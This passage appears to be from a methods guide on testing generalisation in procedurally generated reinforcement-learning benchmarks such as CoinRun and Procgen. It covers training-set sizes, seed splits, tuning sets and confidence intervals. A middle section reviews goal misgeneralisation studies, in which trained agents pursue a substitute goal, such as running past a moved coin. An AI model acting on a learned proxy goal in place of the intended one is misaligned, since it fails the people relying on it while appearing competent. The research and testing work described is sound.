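Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of levels far more widely. They used their game CoinRun, in which the agent runs from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end and dies if it touches an obstacle. They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. They repeated this five times with new training sets and measured each final score over 10,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of levels solved with a small three-layer network and with the deeper network designed for IMPALA.

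| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting below 4,000 levels with the small network. At 4,000 levels, that network still has a generalisation gap of 12 percentage points, while the deeper one has a gap of 2. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the network as well as the game, so a tester who changes the network has to measure the gap again.

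The number of training levels also affects how the networks compare. They score the same on new levels after training on 100 levels, but the deeper one leads by 17.5 points after training on 4,000 and by about 8 points with unlimited levels. A researcher who trained agents on only 100 levels would have concluded that the choice of network didn't affect generalisation.

Agents needed many more levels to generalise in RandomMazes, another of the group's games. The agent has to find a goal but sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, agents with the deeper network and a memory solved 99.2% of those mazes but only 87.5% of new ones. The gap was still sizeable at 20,000 mazes, fell to about one percentage point at 64,000 and disappeared at 128,000.

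### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game from the same study, the training score fell at first and then rose as levels were added. In supervised learning, the training score usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to memorise. The CoinRun-Platforms agent explores a large level to collect coins scattered over platforms, earning a reward of 1 for each coin and another 9 for collecting them all. Every agent trained for 2 billion steps.

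| Training levels | Return on training levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

With 100 levels, the agent has 20 million steps for each one, which is plenty of time to memorise it. With 102,400 levels, it has about 20,000 steps for each, or roughly 20 maximum-length episodes. Its high score must come mostly from skills that work on many levels, because it has too little practice on any one of them. With 1,600 levels, the agent may have too many to memorise well and too few to learn the general skills quickly.

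Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. The generator's levels differ in difficulty, so a large set contains plenty of easy ones where an unskilled agent can earn some reward. What the agent learns there helps it on slightly harder levels, which in turn prepare it for harder ones. In a small set, levels of intermediate difficulty may be missing, and a trick memorised on one level doesn't help with the next.

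Agents trained on unlimited levels scored higher on levels they had never seen (15.9) than agents trained on 100 levels scored on those same 100 levels (14.0). Part of the difference is in how fast the agents learned. Those trained on unlimited levels were still improving after 2 billion steps, and took about 6 billion to level off at a return of around 20.

The table also shows why a closed gap is a poor reason to stop adding training levels. The gap has nearly closed at 6,400 levels, but the return on unseen levels rises by another 4.5 points with an unlimited supply. If the goal is a capable agent, it makes sense to keep adding training levels until the return on unseen levels stops improving.

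### How Procgen settled on 200 and 500 levels

For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on 16 games, training agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. In many games, as in the earlier experiment, the training return rose with the size of the set past some threshold.

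Running that experiment regularly would take too much computing time, so they recommended one training-set size for each difficulty setting. On the hard setting, methods are compared after training on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours of GPU time per run with their implementation. On the easy setting, they train on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about 3 hours. They chose 500 because it is near the point where generalisation begins to appear.

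These numbers have become conventions, but they are deliberately too small for agents to generalise well, which leaves room for one method to do better than another. An agent intended for use, rather than for comparing methods, usually benefits from more levels, provided it trains for long enough.

A tester with a new generator can find a suitable training-set size by training on perhaps five sets of levels, each four times as large as the last, and plotting training and test return against the number of levels. A good size for comparing methods is one where the baseline clearly beats random play on new levels but still has a substantial gap between training and test return. Checking the comparison at a second size is also worthwhile, because the lead changed so much with size in CoinRun.

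### Different tests under one name

Procgen's creators defined two tests, so the benchmark's name alone is not enough to tell which one a paper ran. The sample-efficiency test trains and tests agents on the full distribution of levels, while the generalisation test trains them on a limited set.

Two papers from August 2026 both train on 200 levels for 25 million steps, but they differ in the levels they use and the results they report. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on 200 easy levels and reports returns only on unseen ones, with seeds from 200 upwards. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trains on 100 easy and 100 hard levels. Its learning curves show what it calls "evaluation return", which comes from fresh episodes on the 200 *training*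 levels, and a separate table gives returns on 600 unseen levels. Comparing Liu and colleagues' curves with Chen and colleagues' scores would therefore mean comparing performance on training levels with performance on unseen ones.

Liu and colleagues' two sets of results lead to different conclusions. They studied the critic, the part of PPO that estimates future reward and is used only during training. Its input normally doesn't identify the level the agent is on. They gave the critic, but not the policy, this information in several ways and measured the average improvement over an ordinary critic across the 16 games.

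| What the critic has | Gain on the 200 training levels | Gain on 600 unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustments to its features for each level | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| A separate output for each level | 24.2% | 40.8% |
| Separate outputs, with rescaled targets | 10.0% | 33.3% |

Rescaling the targets makes the third version the weakest of the three on the training levels, but it ranks second on unseen levels. In the game Climber, this version scored below the ordinary critic on the training levels (3.51 against 3.87) and above it on unseen ones (2.13 against 1.40), so which of the two scores higher depends on the levels used for testing.

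Testing on the full distribution without removing the training levels is harmless when there are enough levels. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the easy setting. If a generator has 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, the chance that a random test episode uses one of 200 training seeds is roughly one in 21 million. The same practice would invalidate the test in the five-junction maze, which has only 32 levels.

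Studies that use the same game can train their agents very differently. The CoinRun agents in *Leveraging weights signals* trained on 20 levels for 150,000 steps, less than a thousandth of the 256 million steps in the original CoinRun experiments. This setup suited a study of how generalisation varies between agents, but the scores cannot be compared with those from the original experiments.

### Held-out Procgen scores from 2025 and 2026

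Because of these differences, there is no single best recent score. The table lists four recent results on levels outside the training set (or almost entirely outside it, in Klein and colleagues' case). *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them. Its agents trained entirely inside a learned model of each game, which the researchers had built from a million recorded steps.

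| Work | Training levels | Test levels | Result on the test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güzel and colleagues | Recordings from 200 levels | Seeds from 201 upwards | Best of seven methods in all seven games tested |
| Klein and colleagues | 200 easy | All easy levels | Return 52% higher than earlier agents of the same type |
| Chen and colleagues | 200 easy | Seeds from 200 upwards | Normalised mean 0.40, against 0.33 for PPO |
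| Liu and colleagues | 100 easy, 100 hard | 300 easy, 300 hard | Return 40.8% higher than with an ordinary critic |

Chen and colleagues' result is the easiest to compare with others because it uses the benchmark's standard scale and recommended easy protocol. The scale puts a score near each game's minimum at 0 and one near its maximum at 1. Their method, which is related to DQN but more stable, raised the median score across the games only from PPO's 0.38 to 0.40. Its gains over PPO were largest in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and StarPilot. Maze and Heist, where rewards are rare, remained difficult.

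The percentages in the other rows depend heavily on the baseline. Liu and colleagues divide each game's score by the ordinary critic's score in that game, so a small absolute improvement produces a large percentage gain where that critic scores low. In CaveFlyer, an increase from 1.08 to 2.65 is a gain of 145%. CaveFlyer, BossFight and Climber together account for more than half of the average gain of 40.8%.

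Some of the raw scores are so low that the agents may not have learned anything that transfers. All of Liu and colleagues' agents averaged below 0.3 on unseen Heist levels. Random play earned 3.15 on easy Heist levels in Keshari's tests, so it should earn at least about 1.6 on an equal mix of easy and hard levels, even if it never succeeds on a hard one. Liu and colleagues' scores are probably this low because their test always took the policy's most probable action. Keshari's Heist agents also dropped to 0.45 under that rule, from 2.88 when their actions were sampled as in training. Güzel and colleagues' best method scored 2.91 in Heist, which is also no better than Keshari's figure for random play.

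Newer results are sometimes lower. Güzel and colleagues' agents scored 5.41 in Maze and 2.91 in Heist, well below the 8.3 and 7.4 that ExpGen reached in 2023, but they learned from recordings alone, which is much harder. All these figures also reflect the benchmark's tight limits. For example, Liu and colleagues' standard network has only about 626,000 weights, so its scores are weak evidence of what a much larger system could achieve in these games.

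### Splitting by seed and checking for duplicates

The practical work starts with three separate ranges of level seeds. The sizes below are only an example.

| Set | Level seeds | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 to 199 | All of the agent's practice |
| Tuning | 10,000 to 10,999 | Choosing settings, checkpoints and when to stop |
| Test | 20,000 to 20,999 | One evaluation of the finished agents |

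Consecutive seeds are fine if the generator turns neighbouring seeds into unrelated levels. The seeds have to be split into training and test sets before training starts, and every parallel copy of the environment used for training has to draw only from the training set. Logging the seed of each training episode lets researchers prove afterwards that no test seed was used.

Duplicate levels can greatly inflate a test score. Suppose a generator picks each of the 192 possible three-by-three mazes with equal probability and always uses the same start and goal. On average, 200 training seeds will cover about 65% of the mazes, so about 65% of the "held-out" seeds will produce a maze the agent has trained on. An agent that solves every familiar maze and 30% of new ones would then score about 75% on the test, and the gap between its training and test scores would be about 25 percentage points instead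 of 70.

To find duplicates, the tester can generate every level in the three sets, write out its complete starting state in a standard form, and compare the results. Comparing screenshots would miss identical mazes with different backgrounds. Levels with the same layout may still play out differently, as in the Procgen game Chaser, where the level seed also affects the enemies' decisions. It therefore helps to count exact duplicates and shared layouts separately, then remove from the tuning and test sets any level where a memorised solution would help the agent.

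Large generators rarely have this problem. The generators in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* can make about 10⁸ different levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty. Even so, a few overlaps can occur when the training and test sets are both large. The CoinRun agents with an unlimited supply of levels played about 2 million in training. If 10,000 test seeds were drawn at random from the same 2³² possible seeds, about five would repeat a training seed. Five repeats are far too few to affect the score, but they are easy to prevent by reserving the test seeds first.

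Some levels may also be impossible. Procgen's creators believe that more than 99% of levels in each game are solvable, but the generator doesn't guarantee it. A tester who wants to exclude impossible levels should use a solver to find them before any agent plays. Removing the levels that no agent solved would raise every score and hide failures.

### A separate set for tuning

A test set stops being a fair test once it has influenced the choice of agent. Suppose a researcher saves 20 checkpoints during training, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on its own set of 100 levels. Each score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the highest of the 20 will be about 59% on average. If the researcher reports that score, it will overstate the checkpoint's true success rate by about 9 points on average. Testing every checkpoint on the same levels reduces this inflation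 but doesn't remove it. Choosing among learning rates, network sizes or training runs by their test scores inflates the result in the same way.

Choosing by training return avoids this problem but may not help distinguish between agents. In Zhang and colleagues' small mazes, the best agents all reached the maximum training return, regardless of how they scored on new levels. The researcher can instead compare agents on the tuning set as often as necessary, then evaluate the chosen agent once on the test levels.

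Levels used for tuning still count as levels the method has used, so a claim that it can learn from only 200 levels is weaker if its settings were chosen using another 1,000. In a stricter design, the researcher takes the tuning levels from the 200, for example by training on 160 and tuning on 40, then retrains the final agent on all 200 with the chosen settings. In either design, every method in a comparison needs the same tuning levels and a similar amount of tuning.

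Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects and found that eleven tested on held-out levels, but six of those reported a running average of recent test episodes collected while training continued. None of them trained the policy on those episodes, so no test levels leaked into training. But the average mixes several versions of the policy and doesn't describe any agent that someone could save and use. Saving the final checkpoint, freezing it and testing it separately avoids this.

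### Fixing and publishing the test levels

Researchers should finalise the list of test seeds before they get any results, and test every method on the same list. Otherwise, one method may get easier levels. Keshari found that changing the random seed used to draw test levels was enough to change one of the study's conclusions.

Liu and colleagues' description of their test is a good model. They report the seeds (1000 to 1299, on both the easy and the hard setting), the number of episodes per level, the checkpoint and the rule for choosing actions. The same seed produces different levels under different difficulty settings, and a new version of the generator can also change them, so a complete record includes the generator's version and settings. It also includes the training and tuning seeds, the number of training steps, the rule for choosing checkpoints and any levels removed. Publishing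 the return on each test level lets others check whether a few levels account for the result.

Experimenters must also decide whether to draw new training levels for each repetition or reuse the same set. In the main CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues drew a new set each time, so the spread of their results includes variation due to which levels the agent trained on. When they compared networks at 500 levels, they used the same set throughout. This makes the comparison more direct, but the best network may have done better because of those particular levels. Repeating the comparison with a second training set is a simple way to check.

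A public list of test seeds will eventually stop being a reliable test of generalisation, because researchers keep the methods that happen to do well on it. A level generator makes the list easy to replace. Anyone with the saved agents can draw 1,000 new seeds and run the test again. If a method's lead disappears on the new levels, the lead was probably specific to the old seeds.

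## Testing on levels that differ in kind from the training levels

New seeds produce new levels from the same generator. If some feature is the same on every level the generator makes, an agent can rely on it and get a perfect score on levels it has never seen. Testing on more held-out seeds won't reveal this reliance, because those levels have the feature too.

Cobbe and colleagues put the coin at the right end of every CoinRun level, so an agent that has learned to go right earns the same reward as one that has learned to go to the coin. To find out which of the two an agent has learned, a tester has to build levels that CoinRun's generator would never produce.

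### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained CoinRun agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With that many levels, memorising individual ones is unlikely to explain a high score. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was placed randomly but within reach. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging enemies and obstacles as competently as before. The result was the same across ten training runs.

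The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills on the new levels but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Both result in a return of 0 in CoinRun, so a tester has to record how each episode ended as well as its return.

In training, the coin was always next to a wall, so the agents might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and continued through it every time. Yet the PPO critic's estimates of future reward were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The policy had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

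An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's advantage was only 8% of the gap between the crude policy and a perfect score, and it may simply come from avoiding obstacles.

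Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate of accidental success by making the coin invisible and counting how often their agents would have touched it. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often when it was visible, so they may not have ignored it completely.

### How many exceptions training needs

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the number of episodes in which the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. A reader commenting on an earlier account of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), interpreted the drop at 2% as roughly threefold.

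Small variations around the usual position were less effective. In a maze version of the experiment, agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. Test scores improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

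Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions among the training levels may not be enough to stop an agent from learning a substitute goal. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the substitute goal does badly at the true goal. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and returns range from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere is optimal on the other levels, so it loses at most α in average return, or 0.01 if α is 1%.

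Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it stops within some margin ε of the best return, and α is no larger than ε, the policy with the wrong goal counts as a success. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on which policies the network and algorithm tend to find.

Their experiments used three small maze games and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In one game the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, which Langosco and colleagues had also studied, agents collect keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where agents keep collecting keys they don't need. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and key games and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that helped in CoinRun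 is not a general rule.

The number of exceptions needed also depends on the training method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favour levels with high regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's own. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more practice on them. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when only 1% of the generator's levels were distinguishing. In the key game, however, one method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible return from the agent's own attempts, which rarely went well on the unusual levels. These methods also rely on the reward being correct on the unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

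### Colour or shape?

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in mazes, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The obvious interpretation is that agents learn colour more readily than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the explanation was more complicated because the two objects were not equally easy to see. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The researchers drew new objects in pure colours that stayed visible, and used five-by-five mazes without dead ends so that the agent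 could always reach one object without crossing the other.

The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 held-out levels. In a separate check, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the strongest preference they could expect to see was an agent choosing one object in 80% of episodes.

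Most of the agents strongly favoured the yellow gem over the red line. Several had no preference, although they could still navigate well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem. All the agents were trained with the same procedure, so a single training run could have suggested either that agents favour colour over shape or that they favour shape over colour.

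The likely explanation is the way images are stored. The agent receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking for either red or green, which work equally well in training. A green line contains no red, so an agent that looks for red goes to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that went to the green line were looking for green.

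When agents chose between a red line and a green line on a black background, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent choice between colour and shape was therefore largely a choice between two colour channels, though the remaining variation could have other causes.

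Rare behaviour is easy to miss in such tests. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating very well. If such agents occur once in 512 runs, a tester who trains five agents has about a 1% chance of seeing one.

### When the agent watches the clock

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where reward comes from moving forward. They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect an agent's output. The maps highlighted the clouds, the background textures and the timer, a cue that few testers would think to check. In a familiar level, the timer indicates how far the agent has got, and the background scrolls as the agent moves.

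An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the training target of 5,000 points. The researchers then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 unseen levels. The average test return rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, while the standard deviation between training runs was about 40. Test returns stayed far below 5,000, so the scoreboard was probably only part of the problem.

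Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting: the agent relies on parts of the observation that have no bearing on how the game works. They write the observation as

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the true state of the game. The function f extracts features that mean the same on every level, such as the positions of enemies. The function g_θ produces features that depend on the level θ, such as the background, and h combines the two into one image.

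With a single training level, both parts of the image can contain everything the agent needs. In a simple linear control problem, the agent's action can be

w × (the right action, worked out from f) + (1 − w) × (the right action, worked out from g_θ).

Every value of w gives a perfect score on the training level, but only w = 1 works on other levels. Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of this problem, standard training from random initial weights cannot remove the part that depends on g_θ. They found that in longer problems, the generalisation gap grew roughly as the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

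A tester can check whether an agent relies on irrelevant features by changing only g_θ. The game's difficulty and the correct actions stay the same, so any drop in return must come from the agent's use of those features, provided the new background doesn't hide anything important.

### Familiar values, new combinations and values outside the range

Testers can be more systematic when an environment has controllable factors, which are features they can set directly. Some factors, such as friction or the number of enemies, have an order, while others, such as the colour scheme, do not. Kirk and colleagues use these factors to define three kinds of test.

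In **interpolation**, the test levels lie within the range of values and combinations that the agent trained on. In a test of **new combinations**, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, the agent has trained on each value but never on those values together. In **extrapolation**, at least one value lies outside the training range.

In their example, the factors are friction and gravity. On each training level, one of them is set to a value between 0.5 and 1, and the other is fixed at 1.

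| Friction | Gravity | What the agent met in training | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | This combination | Interpolation |
| 1 | 1 | This combination | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Both values, but never together | New combination |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both values, but never together | New combination |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | This gravity, but never such low friction | Extrapolation |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Neither value | Extrapolation |

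Kirk and colleagues also describe new combinations as points in the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest region without dents that contains every training level. This description doesn't fit their example. The hull there is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so it excludes both (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). The definition in terms of familiar values matches the example and is easier to apply.

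An agent trained on these levels has never encountered low friction and low gravity together, so it has had no chance to learn how they interact. If both had varied freely between 0.5 and 1 in training, testing at (0.5, 0.5) would have been ordinary interpolation. The category of a test level therefore depends on the training set, so a report has to describe both.

To test an agent on new combinations, the tester has to keep those combinations out of training. For example, four kinds of room and four kinds of enemy make 16 pairs. The tester can train the agent on 12 pairs and test it on the other four, as long as every kind of room and every kind of enemy appears in the 12.

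Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation on ordered factors to be easiest, followed by new combinations of unordered factors, then extrapolation on ordered factors. They expect completely new values of unordered factors, such as a kind of object the agent has never seen, to be hardest. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to cope with such values unless the agent has relevant prior knowledge or can adapt during the test. A wide training range should help with extrapolation. For example, an agent trained with one, two and three obstacles is more likely to cope with five than an agent trained with only one.

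### What a seed cannot control

A tester who can choose only the seed cannot run any of these tests. A new seed changes the layout, the enemies and the colours together, so the tester cannot lower the friction and keep the rest of the level the same. It is also not easy to confirm that a combination is new to the agent, because the tester would first have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks driven purely by seeds measure a general kind of success and are poorly suited to research on specific problems.

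Their survey also indicates what generators tend to hold constant. Of the 55 environments they examined, 42 varied the starting state, which includes the layout, and 29 varied the appearance. Only 20 varied the reward, and 19 varied the dynamics, the rules that determine what each action does. Kirk and colleagues point out that changing a level's layout or appearance is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. An agent that does well on a typical benchmark may therefore never have faced a change in physics.

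Because designing enough levels by hand would be impractical, they favour a compromise in which the researcher controls the main factors and the generator fills in the fine detail. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates its floor layouts but lets researchers choose the visual features. In MiniHack, researchers can describe as much of a level as they like and leave the rest to the generator.

This arrangement makes paired tests possible. A tester can generate 1,000 layouts and run the agent on each one twice, once with normal friction and once with reduced friction. Because both sets of runs use the same layouts, a difference between the two averages can't be due to the layouts.

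### Four map generators for one robot

Changing the whole generator is less precise than changing one factor, but it shows how an agent copes when many features change together. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Specialization*, using four map generators and a simulated wheeled robot that steers by laser scanner. "Sparse" scatters obstacles over open ground, "maze" builds corridors with right-angled corners, and "graph" builds corridors that meet at irregular angles. "WFC" (Wave Function Collapse) assembles maps from tiles according to rules about which tiles can be neighbours, in four styles that range from warehouses to caves.

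They trained one policy on each generator and a fifth on all four, for 100 million steps each. They then tested every policy on 1,000 maps from every generator and repeated the experiment for three training runs. The table gives the percentage of maps on which the robot reached its goal. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how far a policy fell behind the policy trained on each unfamiliar generator, averaged over the three it had not trained on.

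| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | WFC | Average shortfall on unfamiliar generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 32.6 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 14.4 |
| WFC | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 6.8 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | (none unfamiliar) |

Each policy would have done well on unseen maps from its own generator, but those scores are a poor guide to how it performed on other kinds of map. The sparse policy had the best score on its own maps but did worst on the others. In mazes it drove straight at the goal and hit a wall 96.7% of the time.

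Some generators made harder maps than others, so comparing scores along a row can be misleading. Comparing down a column avoids this problem because every policy faces the same maps. On sparse maps, the maze policy scored 14.9 points below the sparse policy (84.6% against 99.5%), even though it did better there than on its own mazes (75.1%). It tended to overshoot the goal on open ground and circle it until time ran out. The WFC policy scored 34.5 points lower on mazes than on its own maps, but only 16.2 points lower than the maze policy did on mazes.

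The policy trained on all four generators beat each specialist or came within half a point of it, although it had only about a quarter as much practice on each kind of map. This is good evidence for varied training, but not evidence that the policy can handle a new kind of map, because it had practised on every kind in the test. To test that, Jestel and colleagues would have to train a policy on three generators and test it on the fourth.

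The combined policy was also run on a physical robot. It crossed an arena full of tables, traffic cones and footballs, none of which had appeared in training. In a maze-like layout, it drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. These were individual runs, so they don't show how often either outcome would occur.

### Designing the test

The first step is to list everything the training generator holds constant. Reading the generator's code and looking at a hundred levels side by side both help. The list should include conditions outside the level, such as episode length.

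In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that generalised badly because its training episodes were all short. The agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step tests, the monsters were often all gone after a while, but the agent kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

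The tester then breaks one regularity at a time, starting with those most likely to fail where the agent will be used. In CoinRun, the tester could move the coin while leaving the end wall in place, then change the wall while leaving the coin. If both change at once, either change could explain a failure. Testers can also change two things by accident. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's account, Jacob Hilton pointed out that one agent they analysed had trained on an older version of CoinRun with grey squares in the corner of the screen. The moved-coin levels came from a newer version without the squares, so the agent faced a second, unintended change. Looking at the exact images the agent receives, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did, can reveal such differences.

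As with the altered Atari games, the new levels should be no harder than the originals. Moving the coin closer to the start, for example, usually shortens the task. When the difficulty is in doubt, the tester can train a comparison agent on the altered levels and use its score as a standard. Some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' test levels were impossible to solve, so they used agents trained only on distinguishing levels to establish what return was realistic. The tester also needs to measure how well an agent can score by accident, either by running a crude policy or by making the goal invisible.

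Finally, the tester has to confirm that the correct behaviour is still defined and that an agent could have learned it from the training levels. Sometimes the reward changes between levels, so that the agent should fetch a key on one and a ball on another. Kirk and colleagues note that the agent then often needs some indication of the goal, because otherwise no single policy can solve every level. One check is to train an agent on both original and altered levels. If it does well on both, as the robot policy trained on all four generators did, one policy can handle both kinds.

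That check shows that the task is possible, but not that the original training levels contained enough information to learn it. To test the training levels, the tester can write down the most plausible wrong rule, such as "go right", and look for levels where it earns less reward than the intended rule. If there are none, the training reward cannot favour the intended rule.

### Is it fair to move the coin?

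By that standard, the moved-coin test looks unfair. In every training level, going right earned exactly as much reward as going to the coin, so an agent that goes right has learned a rule that fits all its evidence. Langosco and colleagues accept that the training levels leave the goal underspecified. In the earlier account, jbkjr and Langosco say that the outcome in such cases depends on the agent's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of rule that its network and training algorithm tend to produce first.

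The objection is a good reason not to treat a failure on such a test as proof of a poor learning method, since another method might pass only because its biases happen to match what the designer intended. But the result is just as useful to someone who plans to use the agent where coins can be anywhere, because they need to know that it will run past the coins even if the learning method isn't at fault.

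A tester can compare learning methods more fairly by adding some training levels that show which goal is intended. Once a few per cent of the coins are in random places, the evidence favours the coin as the goal, and the tester can reasonably ask which method learns this from the fewest such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments of this kind.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points. The goal was not ambiguous, since the agent could observe that its rewards were negative. But its guide had always been reliable in training, so the agent had had little reason to learn what to do when the guide was wrong.

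Even when training leaves the goal open, one response can be better than another. Ghosh and colleagues' earlier argument about uncertainty applies to the moved coin. An agent that treated both rules as plausible would touch the coin on its way and then, if the episode didn't end, carry on to the right. This usually adds little time and succeeds under either rule, so running past the coin is a poor choice even for an agent that cannot know which rule is correct. The choice between a yellow gem and a red line is different in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's version, because touching either object ends the episode. The agent has to pick one, and nothing in its training makes either choice better.

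## Scoring the test and stating its uncertainty

Suppose an agent solves 70% of its held-out mazes. That figure would change if the tester trained a new agent in the same way or drew new mazes, because training runs differ in their initial weights and experience, and mazes differ in difficulty. Chance also affects the result of each episode, often because the policy chooses its actions with some randomness.

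### A formula for the uncertainty

If a tester trains R agents with one method and tests each agent once on the same L levels, the variance of the average score is approximately

Var(mean) = s_run²/R + s_level²/L + s_rest²/(RL).

Here s_run is the standard deviation between runs and s_level is the standard deviation between levels. The last term covers all other variation, including chance within an episode and the tendency of a particular run to do well on particular levels. The square root of the total is the standard error. With plenty of data, a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average.

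Adding runs doesn't reduce the second term, nor does adding levels reduce the first. In a fixed environment L is 1, so the tester can't estimate s_level. If ten runs all score about 98% on one maze, the tester knows the score for that maze precisely, but not how much scores vary between mazes. Similarly, Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeating a fixed set of questions to a language model shows how much its answers vary, but not how much its score depends on the choice of questions.

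If a single agent solves 70% of levels, its result on each level, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the agent plays each of L levels once, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.21/L), which is 4.6 percentage points with 100 levels and 1.4 with 1,000.

Those figures describe one trained agent. A claim about the learning method must also account for variation between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 8 points, it contributes 8/√3 = 4.6 points to the standard error with three runs, and testing on more levels does not reduce this. Reducing it to 1.4 points would take more than 30 runs.

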